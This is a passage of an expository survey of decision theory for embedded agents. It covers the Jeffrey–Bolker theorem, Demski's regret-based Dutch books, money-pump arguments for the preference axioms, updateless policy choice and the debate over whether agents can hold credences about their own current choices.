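We can picture these conditions by drawing each proposition as an arrow that goes $P(A)$ to the right and $P(A)\,U(A)$ up, so that a higher slope means better news. Laying the arrows of two incompatible propositions end to end gives the arrow for their disjunction. Preferences determine only which arrows have higher slopes, and we can stretch or slant the whole picture without changing that order. The condition $ad - bc > 0$ rules out flipping the picture into its mirror image, which would reverse the agent's preferences. The other two conditions give $T$ a probability of 1 and every other proposition a positive probability. If $c = 0$, only the zero and unit of desirability change. Otherwise the probabilities change as well.

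For example, suppose Ana has applied to a university and thinks four replies equally likely. Setting $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1/2$ and $d = 1$ gives her a different set of credences and desirabilities:

| News | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place with a scholarship | 1/4 | 1.5 | 7/16 | 6/7 |
| A place without a scholarship | 1/4 | 0.5 | 5/16 | 2/5 |
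| Waiting list | 1/4 | −0.5 | 3/16 | −2/3 |
| Rejection | 1/4 | −1.5 | 1/16 | −6 |
| A place, with or without a scholarship | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Waiting list or rejection | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

On the original numbers, Ana thinks she is as likely as not to get a place, while on the new ones she is fairly confident of a place and would be much more upset not to get one. Her preferences are the same on both. For example, she is indifferent between "a place without a scholarship" and "a scholarship or the waiting list", which are each worth 0.5 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one. Both sets of credences obey the probability laws, so this problem is separate from the one raised by the rival representations that the philosopher Lyle Zynda describes, in which the numbers for belief break those laws.

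Savage could settle the football fan's credences by assuming that the value of an outcome never varies with the state. The same assumption wouldn't help with Ana, because each proposition already has a single desirability in each description. Her preferences do settle the ratio between the probabilities of equally good propositions, because switching descriptions multiplies those probabilities by the same factor. Impartiality lets us measure this ratio.

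How much the probabilities can change depends on the range of the agent's desirabilities. Suppose the desirabilities in Ana's algebra come as close as we like to 2 and −2 but never reach them. Then $c$ can be anything from −1/2 to 1/2, and her credence in getting a place can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. If other propositions have desirabilities approaching 100 and −100, $c$ must be between −0.01 and 0.01, and the credence between 0.495 and 0.505. If desirability is unbounded both above and below, $c$ must be zero, and only one probability fits.

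Savage's theory doesn't allow unlimited utilities, because they would let the agent construct a gamble with infinite expected utility, such as one that yields a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Broome explains that Jeffrey's agent can't construct this gamble because it can't attach chosen probabilities to prizes. But he complains that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unlimited in both directions. Having no best or worst proposition isn't enough, and the exact condition Jeffrey found is hard to interpret. It is also hard to see why an agent would be irrational if there were a limit to how good or bad things could get.

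### Adding beliefs or conditionals

A more direct solution is to also use the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1999 that the probability becomes unique if the agent also ranks propositions by likelihood in a way that meets certain axioms. According to Herrmann, the philosopher Arif Ahmed achieved the same in 2014 by adding only judgements that two propositions are equally likely. Once we know that an agent's beliefs and preferences fit some probability and desirability, a single such judgement can be enough. If Ana finds getting a place exactly as likely as not getting one, the new numbers in the table are wrong, and so are all others with $c \neq 0$.

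With this addition, the theorem no longer derives beliefs from preferences alone. The probability laws now rest partly on axioms about belief, which need their own defence. But Ana surely has some opinion about how likely she is to get a place, and it would be strange to ignore that opinion just because it doesn't show up in her preferences.

The philosopher Richard Bradley used only preferences, but his agent also ranks conditionals, such as "if the coin lands heads, Ana will get a place". In *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, he proved that the probability is then unique, and desirability is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. The probability of "if $A$ then $B$" equals the probability of $B$ given $A$. *A unified Bayesian decision theory* (Bradley 2007) uses preferences of this kind to derive both Savage's theory and Jeffrey's as special cases. This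 works because a set of conditionals, one for each way the coin might land, is much like one of Savage's acts. The drawback is that Ana must again rank propositions that link her application to a coin.

Conditionals also need an unusual kind of proposition. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no ordinary proposition's probability always equals the probability of $B$ given $A$. Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) avoids this result by representing a conditional with more than one possible world at a time, including worlds that would be actual if its first part were true.

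### An infinite algebra for a finite agent

Jeffrey's framework has two advantages for an embedded agent. The algebra can include propositions about the agent itself, such as "I will break the egg" or "I will be less confident tomorrow", and combine them freely with propositions about everything else. The agent also never has to rank anything it considers impossible. Averaging rules out propositions with probability zero, because if $B$ had probability zero, "$A$ or $B$" would be as good as $A$ even when the agent prefers $A$ to $B$. Bolker responded that the agent can leave such propositions out.

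Jeffrey thought avoiding impossible gambles also made his measurements more trustworthy. In a passage Herrmann quotes, Jeffrey considers asking someone to rank a gamble in which a coin toss decides whether there will be a nuclear war. To take this seriously, the person would have to believe "alarming and bizarre hypotheses" about whoever was offering the gamble. Believing them would change the person's credences about war, which are among what we were trying to measure.

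The atomless algebra is much less suitable. An agent that can represent only ten yes-or-no questions can't split a proposition that answers all ten. Demski has defended atomlessness on the ground that an agent can always add further detail to a possibility it imagines. This is a good reason not to treat any level of detail as final, but Bolker's theorem requires the agent to already have preferences at every level of detail, and a finite agent could only ever form some of them.

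In 1978 the philosopher Zoltan Domotor proved a version of the theorem that also covers finite algebras. Bolker's axioms are sufficient for a probability and desirability to exist, but they aren't all necessary, since a finite agent can have both without an atomless algebra. Domotor looked for conditions that were necessary as well as sufficient. His main axiom is so complicated that Demski called it "totally inscrutable" to anyone who hasn't read Domotor's notation carefully. Preferences must satisfy this axiom for the probability and desirability to exist, but an agent has little independent reason to have preferences that do.

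The numbers are also much less unique. If Ana distinguishes only between getting a place and not getting one, we can infer from her preferences that a place would be good news and no place would be bad news. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits these preferences, and so do any two desirabilities in the right order. More propositions would only narrow the range. Domotor's theorem also allows infinitely small probabilities and infinitely large or small desirabilities, so we have to choose a number system as well.

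Another approach treats the finite agent's algebra as part of an infinite one. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, start with an ideal agent that has evaluated every proposition in an atomless algebra. A bounded agent has only a coarse part of this algebra, but can refine its options by noticing different ways to carry them out. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. London and Mohseni require an option's current desirability to equal the desirability the agent expects it to have after refinement. They prove that, under some further conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its options before it chooses.

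This is a realistic picture of how a limited agent might add detail as needed. But the model gives the bounded agent a probability and desirability taken from the ideal agent, so it doesn't show that the bounded agent's own limited preferences determine them. We would also need a reason why the bounded agent should approximate the ideal one. Bradley considers the standard theory essentially correct for someone who has reached a judgement on everything relevant to a decision and thought through the implications. But he says that people are rarely in this position and that rationality doesn't require them to have opinions about everything.

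The theorem also doesn't specify which propositions are options, so someone has to supply the list from outside, as London and Mohseni do. Even with a list, the best news and the best choice may differ. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If you are 90% sure that your twin will do the same as you, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty has a desirability of 1.6. But you get more by being nasty whatever your twin does. Broome thinks you should be nasty, and concludes that Jeffrey's theory is better as a theory of what is good than as a theory of what to choose. Learning that you were going to be nice would be good news, and the theory correctly captures this. Those who think you should be nice can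 use the same numbers to guide their choice.

### Trades that make a proposition true

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski derives a Jeffrey-style theory without assuming an atomless algebra or Impartiality. The derivation extends de Finetti's betting argument to preferences between propositions. The agent starts with a proposition that holds in its situation, some money, and perhaps some contracts that pay out if certain propositions are true. A bookie offers it a series of swaps, then tests whether propositions are true and settles the contracts. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that makes the agent regret the result however the tests turn out, with a definite loss in at least one case.

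Regret is hard to define when a swap can change the facts. Suppose the agent pays $10 for a contract that pays $1 if it rains. If it rains, the agent should regret the swap, because it would have rained anyway. But suppose the agent pays $10 to have a dirty window cleaned, and the bookie then checks that the window is clean. The agent could not have kept the $10 and still had a clean window, because the window is clean as a result of the swap.

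Demski therefore uses two definitions of regret. If the agent ends up with the proposition it started with, and only its money and contracts have changed, we compare its result with what it would have had if it had refused every swap and the tests had turned out the same way. If it has swapped its proposition for another, the tests might have turned out differently without the swap, so it regrets the result only if that result is no better than *any* result its starting position could have led to under the same tests. For example, an agent that pays $10 for a clean window regrets it only if a clean window without the $10 is no better than a dirty window with it.

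Demski uses these definitions to show that a bookie can exploit an agent that violates Averaging. Suppose an agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, but ranks "$A$ or $B$" above both. The bookie starts it with $A$, charges a small fee to swap $A$ for "$A$ or $B$", and then tests $A$. The agent ends up with either $A$ or $B$, minus the fee, and would have been better off keeping $A$. If it instead ranks "$A$ or $B$" below both, the bookie starts it with "$A$ or $B$" and charges it to swap this for $B$. Without the swap, it would have ended up with $A$ or $B$ without paying. Similar arguments with contracts establish the probability laws and the formula for desirability.

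This argument is a much better reason to accept Averaging than its intuitive appeal, but it depends on many assumptions about money and contracts. The agent must value each contract independently of the others it holds, an assumption that also weakened de Finetti's argument. It must also be able to hold fractional and negative numbers of contracts. A finite algebra of propositions is enough, but the agent still needs preferences over infinitely many imaginary deals.

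Demski's definition of regret covers only some of the ways an agent's trades can affect the world. Suppose the opponent is the courier from the earlier example, who can sell the agent a bet that a parcel will arrive by noon and then deliver it late. Buying a bet doesn't change which proposition the agent has, so under this definition the parcel counts as one that would have been late anyway, even though the courier was late because of the bet. Demski was uneasy about the definition and thought it would be more natural to compare the agent with agents that have other preferences. But then a bookie could make every rational agent regret its preferences by rewarding irrational ones.

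### Values without complete worlds

A utility function usually assigns a number to every complete possible world, and the value of anything less specific is an average over the worlds where it holds. In 2020, Demski argued that an agent doesn't need such a function. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent assigns desirabilities directly to propositions, and these only have to satisfy the averaging formula. Bolker's atomless algebra contains no proposition that describes a complete world, because every consistent proposition can be split into more specific ones. An agent can therefore care about people and tables without working out how to define them in terms of particles.

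Demski also argued that an agent's preferences can be sensible even if no program can compute its utility function on complete worlds. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day, and gets 10 if it ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A complete world is then an infinite list of days. A program evaluating the world in which the agent never presses the button would have to check every day, so it would never finish. But the agent only needs an expected value. Suppose its credence that it will press the button for the first time on day $t$ is $1/2^{t+1}$, which leaves a credence of 1/2 that it never will. After $n$ days without pressing, its credence that it will ever press the button is $1/(1 + 2^n)$. The expected value starts at 0 and falls to about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two. The agent can easily compute this, and since pressing the button is worth 10, it should do so immediately.

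Vanessa Kosoy objected that this example works only because Demski chose convenient credences. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. We can compute the probability of any sequence of events over finitely many days by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. So the agent can't compute the desirability of its situation, even though it assigns desirabilities to propositions rather than worlds.

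Kosoy also doubted that we need to allow for such preferences. If each extra day of waiting made you a little better off, but waiting forever was the worst option, there would be no best plan. Demski replied that he wanted a theory broad enough to include preferences that people might really have, and that an agent without a best plan could still try to limit its losses.

Kosoy agreed that an agent shouldn't need to know physics before it can have preferences about things like people and tables. But she pointed out that a utility function could use whatever large-scale description the agent cares about, while the agent learns the small-scale details separately. She also thought that Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how desirabilities should change with new observations. Both objections leave Demski's main point intact,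 since Bolker's theorem does derive desirabilities without mentioning complete worlds. But an embedded agent also has to compute those desirabilities, and Kosoy's random program shows that replacing worlds with propositions doesn't guarantee that it can.

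## Exploitation arguments for the preference axioms

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker all assume that the agent has complete and transitive preferences, but none shows that incomplete or intransitive preferences harm an agent. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, complains that people in AI safety have cited these theorems for over a decade as if they did. Showing harm requires a separate argument, usually one that describes a money pump. Such arguments may also help predict which agents we will meet, because, as Levine suggests, competition may select against exploitable agents. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) constructs a pump, or something close to one, for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

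### Preferences that go in a circle

In Gustafsson's example, it is 1955 and a university has offered you a full professorship with a salary of $5,000. You would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, you prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean offers you these swaps one at a time, and you pay him $20 for each. You end up with your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

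This works only if you treat every swap as your last. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions that assumption. Suppose you know the dean will offer exactly these three swaps. You can predict that if you became an associate professor, you would then pay to be a full professor again. So you stop at the assistant professorship, having paid $20 for a job you prefer to your original one.

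Gustafsson and Rabinowicz showed in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) that a different order of offers works against people who plan ahead. Suppose the dean first asks for $20 to leave your full professorship alone. If you refuse, he will offer to make you an associate professor instead, and if you refuse that, an assistant professor. You know you would accept the last offer, so refusing the associate professorship would make you an assistant professor. You prefer being an associate professor to that, so you would accept the associate professorship. Refusing to pay the $20 would therefore make you an associate professor, and you pay to avoid that. You could have kept your full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

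Reasoning backwards from the last choice often requires assuming that you would still choose rationally after making a mistake. This pump doesn't require that assumption, because paying ends the sequence. Gustafsson adds that with enough rounds the dean could charge you over $1,000,000, provided that small changes in your wealth don't affect which jobs you prefer.

### Options the agent can't compare

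Thornley imagines choosing between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were exactly indifferent, adding $100 to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If the extra $100 doesn't do that, you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when such tests reveal incompleteness, and argue that incompleteness need not be a problem for rational choice.

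Having to choose between two options doesn't mean you prefer one, because you might pick arbitrarily. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people whose judgements developers use to align AI systems generally have to state a preference for one option or the other, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Completeness doesn't require a finite agent to store a ranking of every pair of options. Gustafsson compares the agent to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum on request. That answers the worry about memory, but the agent's procedure for comparing options might still return "neither".

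Suppose you start with the egg and $100. Someone offers you the album for both, and you accept, since you don't prefer the egg and $100 to the album. They then offer you the egg alone for the album. You don't prefer the album to the egg, so you may accept again, and you have lost $100. But your preferences allowed you to refuse either swap, so an opponent can't count on winning anything.

Thornley's solution is to never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and $100, you would keep the album rather than take the egg alone. If you can foresee the offers and your strict preferences are transitive, this rule never makes you act against a preference. Suppose it did after you gave up $X$, by forbidding $Y$, which is worse than $X$, and leaving you only $Z$, which is worse than $Y$. By transitivity, $Z$ is also worse than $X$, so giving up $X$ could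 only have made you worse off. You would have foreseen this and kept $X$. Seamus Bradley also concludes in *Pick the sugar* that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because the egg with $100 is no longer available when you choose between the album and the egg alone. Letting it affect your choice is like finishing a bad meal because you have paid for it. Without the rule, he can build a pump that forces you to lose. You again start with the egg and $100, and you know that you will get these offers, in this order, until you accept one:

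1. Pay $10 to end the offers.
2. Pay $20 to end the offers.
3. Swap the egg and the $100 for the album.
4. Swap the egg and the $100 for the same album with a torn cover.

Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't leave yourself a later choice that might make you worse off and can't make you better off. If you reached offer 4, you might take the torn album, which is worse than the intact one, and nothing you could get then is better than the intact one. So you should accept offer 3. At offer 2, you would then be choosing between the album and the egg with $80. You can't compare these, so you might pay the $20. That would be worse than paying $10 at offer 1, and the album would be no better than paying $10, so you should accept offer 1, even though you could have kept the egg and all your money by refusing every offer.

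The precaution seems excessive for an agent that controls its later choices. An agent that follows Thornley's rule won't take the torn album after refusing the intact one, so it can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson replies that taking the torn album at that point would not be irrational, even if the agent were certain it wouldn't do so. He may be right about rationality, but an agent that reliably refuses the torn album loses nothing.

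A different reply is that an agent that follows the rule will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. *Why not subagents* claims that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. The claim is most convincing when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice you get:

| Coin | Your options |
|---|---|
| Heads | The egg, or the album with $100 |
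| Tails | The egg with $100, or the album |

Thornley's rule allows you to take the egg on heads and the album on tails, because you never choose anything worse than what you turned down. But the opposite plan gives you the same chances of the egg and the album, plus $100 either way. No complete ranking could lead you to the worse plan, because it would have to put the egg above the album with $100 and the album above the egg with $100. Each of the other three plans fits some complete ranking. To be sure of avoiding the worse plan, you have to coordinate your choices as if you had a complete ranking, even though you will make only one of those choices.

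One could deny that choosing the worse plan is a mistake, since neither result of the toss leaves you with something worse than the other plan would have given you. This defence relies on the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory that combines this principle with incomplete preferences violates transitivity. He considers that violation a more serious fault than incompleteness.

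*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for choosing over time that is meant to keep an agent with incomplete preferences from accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains. A commenter objected that such an agent would somehow pick a plan when turned on, and act from then on as if its preferences were complete. This is a good objection to the hope that incompleteness would have a lasting effect on behaviour. But the agent might have picked a different plan, so the utilities that describe its later behaviour did not exist before it chose.

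*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) argues for completeness without appealing to exploitation. Suppose a musician's life and a surgeon's are incomparable, and remain so if the musician's improves slightly. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two children becomes a musician and which becomes a surgeon. In another, both become slightly happier musicians on heads and both become surgeons on tails. Each child has better prospects in the second lottery, so it seems better overall. Yet each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues hold that one lottery can't be better than another unless some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, so they conclude that the two lives must be comparable. This argument is harder to dismiss than money-pump arguments because it doesn't depend on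 what the agent will do later. But it applies to judgements about what is good for people, and an agent's preferences need not follow those judgements.

Representation theorems are possible without Completeness, which the economist Robert Aumann thought "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Theorists have since represented incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the family agrees. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a recent result of this kind. Real choices may violate Transitivity as well. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choice data that show incompleteness and intransitivity together, whereas most existing models allow only one.

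Thornley also argues that if the pump for Completeness fails, the others fail with it, because Gustafsson assumes Completeness when arguing for the remaining axioms. This is true of the axioms at full strength, but Gustafsson also defends some weaker requirements without assuming Completeness. One of these, Suzumura consistency, forbids any cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires only this condition, and neither Completeness nor Transitivity.

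### Independence and sticking to a plan

Allais's example also suggests a pump for Independence. Suppose one of 100 tickets will be drawn, and you hold a gamble that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing on the rest. Like many people in Allais's example, you prefer it to $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. But you like certainty, so if you learned that the winning ticket was between 1 and 34, you would rather have $2,400 for sure than the gamble. This violates Independence, because the two preferences differ only in whether tickets 35 to 100, which pay nothing under either option, are still possible.

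An opponent tells you that if the winning ticket is between 1 and 34, they will offer you $2,400 for your gamble before revealing the number. They will withdraw the offer if you pay them $5 now. You know you would accept the $2,400, which would leave you with a 34% chance of $2,400 instead of a 33% chance of $2,500. You prefer the 33% chance of $2,500, so you pay. Whichever ticket wins, you have $5 less than if you had refused both offers.

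You want to abandon your plan partway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. An agent that never does this is called dynamically consistent. If it also ignores possibilities that have been ruled out, it must have the same preference between the gamble and the $2,400 before and after learning that the ticket is between 1 and 34, as Independence requires. So anyone who rejects Independence has to give up dynamic consistency or let ruled-out possibilities affect their choices.

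Resolute choice is the second way out. You decide at the start to refuse the $2,400 and stick to that decision. Gustafsson considers six versions and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. If you refuse the $2,400 while preferring to take it, you act against your own preference. If adopting the plan changes your preference, you escape only by giving up the preference that caused the problem. You could also care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but by then tickets 35 to 100 have been ruled out, and it is hard to see why they should still matter.

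This is convincing for tickets, but less so when people care how a decision is made. Suppose a couple can't agree which of two cities to move to, and would rather toss a coin than let either partner decide. If they always acted on that preference, they would toss again after every result, so it makes more sense to accept the first one. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has defended preferences of this kind, and *On Money-Pump Arguments* mentions his counterexample to Independence as one reason for doubting the axioms. A defender of Independence can reply, as with Allais, that moving to a city after a fair toss is a different outcome from moving there because one partner decided.

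### Why Continuity has no money pump

Suppose you violate Continuity by refusing to accept any risk of death, however small, for money. You would then pay $1 to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. Someone who could expose you to such risks could charge you $1 a million times, and you would have spent $1,000,000 to remove a total risk of about one in a million.

Suppose you rank gambles first by the risk of death and then by expected money. This ranking violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. You would pay any amount to reduce the risk even slightly, which is costly, but you get something you want each time. If you follow the ranking with foresight, no finite series of trades can leave you with what you started with minus some money. Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger principle, that you shouldn't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in your chances.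 He concedes that this may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what you could keep for free. Opponents of the principle can describe the same preferences with infinite utilities, which Demski's derivation from regret also had to allow.

### Offers that depend on the agent

Money-pump arguments assume that the agent faces a fixed tree of possible offers and knows the whole tree. As with Dutch books, a loss to someone who knows more than you need not show that your preferences are at fault. An embedded agent rarely knows every offer it will get, so its losses are weak evidence that its preferences are at fault. The length of the tree also matters. Suppose someone keeps offering you more money, but will take it all back and charge a fee if you accept every offer in an endless series. Accepting each offer seems sensible if you prefer more money to less, although Gustafsson argues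 that foresight would save you from the loss.

The dean's two money pumps also rely on different assumptions about how an agent predicts its own choices. One works if the agent ignores the later offers, and the other works if it foresees exactly how it will respond to them. An agent that is wrong or unsure about its future choices may escape both, or may lose money even if its preferences satisfy the axioms.

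Suppose you could bind your future self by signing a promise to refuse all the dean's job offers. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option the original tree didn't contain, and that he can attach a cost to it. If signing costs $30, you will pay the dean his $20 instead. If it costs $5, you will sign and lose $5. But if it is free, you lose nothing. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that merely adopting a plan could make you unable to abandon it, because we don't experience planning that way. But how people experience planning tells us little about a computer program, whose programmer may be able to fix its later choices at almost no cost.

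Other people's predictions also matter, because the dean has no reason to ask if he can tell that you will refuse everything. But someone else, like the bookie in Demski's argument who rewards irrational agents, might pay people to have circular preferences, so no set of preferences is safe in every environment.

### Choosing a whole policy in advance

A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible observation. An agent that takes Savage's "Look before you leap" literally chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, and then follows that policy whatever it learns. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless.

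An agent that chooses a policy avoids the money pumps because it compares the wasteful plan with a better one. Refusing all the dean's offers is better than paying $20, so an updateless professor won't pay. The professor still has no best policy, because their preferences among the three jobs are circular, but they can pick any of the jobs without losing money. An updateless ticket holder compares the overall chances and refuses both offers. In the coin toss with the egg and the album, the agent compares plans that cover both results, so it can reject the worse plan. Exploitation therefore gives an updateless agent little reason to satisfy Independence, or even to avoid circular preferences.

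An agent that satisfies all four axioms can still pay to bind itself to a policy that an updateless agent would follow without being bound. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \cdot 100 = \$4{,}950$. Once the coin lands tails, paying only loses $100, so an agent that maximizes expected utility given what it now knows will refuse. If it foresaw this refusal, it would pay someone $1,000 before the toss to force it to pay on tails.

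To compare policies, however, the agent needs a prior, a set of probabilities for everything it might observe. Savage derived probabilities from preferences that already satisfied his axioms, but an updateless agent needs probabilities before it can show that its preferences are harmless. This is a minor problem for an agent like AIXI, which comes with a prior, but an embedded agent has no obvious point in its history at which to fix one. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin and asks for $100 if the digit is even, which it is. The agent does better by paying under a prior that treats even and odd as equally likely, but by refusing under a prior that already includes the correct digit. It therefore has to decide how much of the mathematics it knows to leave out of its prior.

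The prior also has to cover every offer the policy is supposed to handle. The number of possible policies grows as quickly as the number of propositions to which Cox's agent had to assign plausibilities. A small agent could use shortcuts to search the policies, but it can't plan a response to an offer it has never imagined.

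## Beliefs about one's own choices

Almost everyone agrees that an agent can predict its own later choices, as someone does when they foresee how they would respond to a money pump. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can also have a credence about the choice it is making right now. If it can, Savage's theorem leaves out some of its beliefs, as Elliott objected. If it can't, the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem requires act credences that no agent has while choosing.

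### Betting on what you are about to do

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have credences about things under one's control. One of his arguments concerns de Finetti's method of measuring an agent's credence by the price it would pay for a bet. When the bet is on the agent's own act, that price doesn't behave like a credence.

Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth 10 to it, or B, which is worth 9. Without a bet, it will do A. We offer it a bet that pays $S$ if it does B. If it buys the bet for $p$ and does B, it ends up with $9 + S - p$. If it declines the bet and does A, it gets 10, so it will pay at most $S - 1$.

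| The bet on B pays | Highest price | Price divided by payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 |

If these prices measured a belief, all four numbers in the last column would be the same. They differ because a larger payout gives the agent a better reason to do B. A bet on A is worth its full payout because the agent was going to do A anyway. With payouts of 10, the prices would then imply a credence of 1 in A and 0.9 in B. But the agent won't buy both bets at those prices, because once it has bought the bet on B, it will pay at most 1 for the bet on A. The prices therefore don't allow a Dutch book, even though the implied credences sum to more than 1.

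Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses the bet on A to make a different argument. If the price measures a credence, the agent is certain that it will do A. But Levi holds that an option is available only if the agent thinks there is a serious possibility of taking it. B is then unavailable, and A is the best available option because it is the only one. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the rule "choose the best available option" would never exclude anything. Levi concludes that, to avoid this, an agent shouldn't assign credences to its options while it is choosing among them.

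Levi claims only that act credences are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that they are incoherent. Spohn likewise argued that an agent compares what its acts would lead to, and that how likely it is to perform them doesn't matter. Levi therefore rejects Jeffrey's theory as a logic of decision, and keeps theories that use only the probabilities of consequences given each act. He also denies that making a series of choices is equivalent to choosing one plan for the whole series, an equivalence that some arguments for Completeness assume.

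### Do the bets show that there is no credence?

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, replies that the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. Before we offer the bet, the agent thinks it unlikely that it will do B. A large enough payout makes B attractive, and therefore likely. The bet is then a bad measure of the agent's earlier probability for B, but the agent still had that probability before we offered the bet.

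Rabinowicz adds that the betting argument would also rule out credences about future acts, because a bet on B can give the agent a reason to do B even if B is something it might do next week. But Spohn and Levi both let agents predict their future acts. Levi answers that it depends on the context. Someone who can't control whether B happens will pay for a bet on B according to how likely they think B is, whatever their preference between A and B. He is right about when prices measure credences, but this doesn't show that an agent has no credence when prices don't measure it.

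In reply to Levi, Joyce accepts that an agent is certain of its act once it has finished deliberating, but denies that this makes it certain while it is still deliberating. On Joyce's account, the agent's confidence that it will decide on A rises and falls as A looks better or worse than the alternatives. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent gets evidence for them by adopting them. Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is always a bad argument, but he thinks we need act credences to explain what it means for an agent to see an act as under its control.

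Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that an agent without credences about its own acts would have to give up many other credences too. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that his wife will worry. The same is true of anything else that depends on his choice in this way. An embedded agent would have to give up especially many credences. A robot's choice of route affects its position, its battery level and what the people nearby will do, and it would be strange if the robot had no credences about any of these until it had chosen a route.

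It is still odd to treat one's own choice as just another thing to forecast. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes someone who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a variant, she would certainly do the training but has to win a place in a lottery with a 30% chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner can decide to keep training and can't decide to win the lottery, so if she treats the cases alike, she treats her training as if it weren't up to her. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The runner should still take her record into account, for example by finding someone to train with.

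### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that gaps like Hájek's are harmless and common. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, which she is still considering. Reporting her credence as 75% would now be misleading, but she has not yet replaced it. Any reasoner that takes time to update will have gaps like this, and deliberating is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do.

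They also offer a deeper explanation, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask me whether I believed yesterday that it would rain, I try to remember my state of mind. If you ask whether I believe it is raining now, I look out of the window. If you ask what I am going to order while I am reading the menu, I think about what would be good to eat rather than study my past orders, and I find out what I will do by deciding. On this view, deliberation is a different way of learning about my choice rather than a state of ignorance about it, and while I am deliberating I can't also treat the choice as something to predict.

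In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Ramsey defined credence by its role in choosing between gambles, and on that definition an agent has no credences about the gamble it is currently considering. Joyce's model contains half-formed intentions, which have a strength and a content and can therefore obey the probability laws. Joyce calls them beliefs, but Ramsey would have called them intentions. Both accept that a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about what it is likely to do. Even a Ramsey-style agent could have credences about its own acts if it carried a phone that predicted its choices and we counted the phone as part of the agent.

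This seems right about Joyce and Levi, but the choice of words affects what the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem proves. The theorem assigns a probability to "I will do A" and to every combination of that proposition with others. If the number assigned to "I will do A" is the strength of an intention, the theorem doesn't show that all of the agent's probabilities are beliefs.

### Acts the agent is certain it won't perform

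Allowing act credences causes trouble when they reach zero. To work out the desirability of A, Jeffrey's agent needs the probability of each possible result $B$ given A:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}.$$

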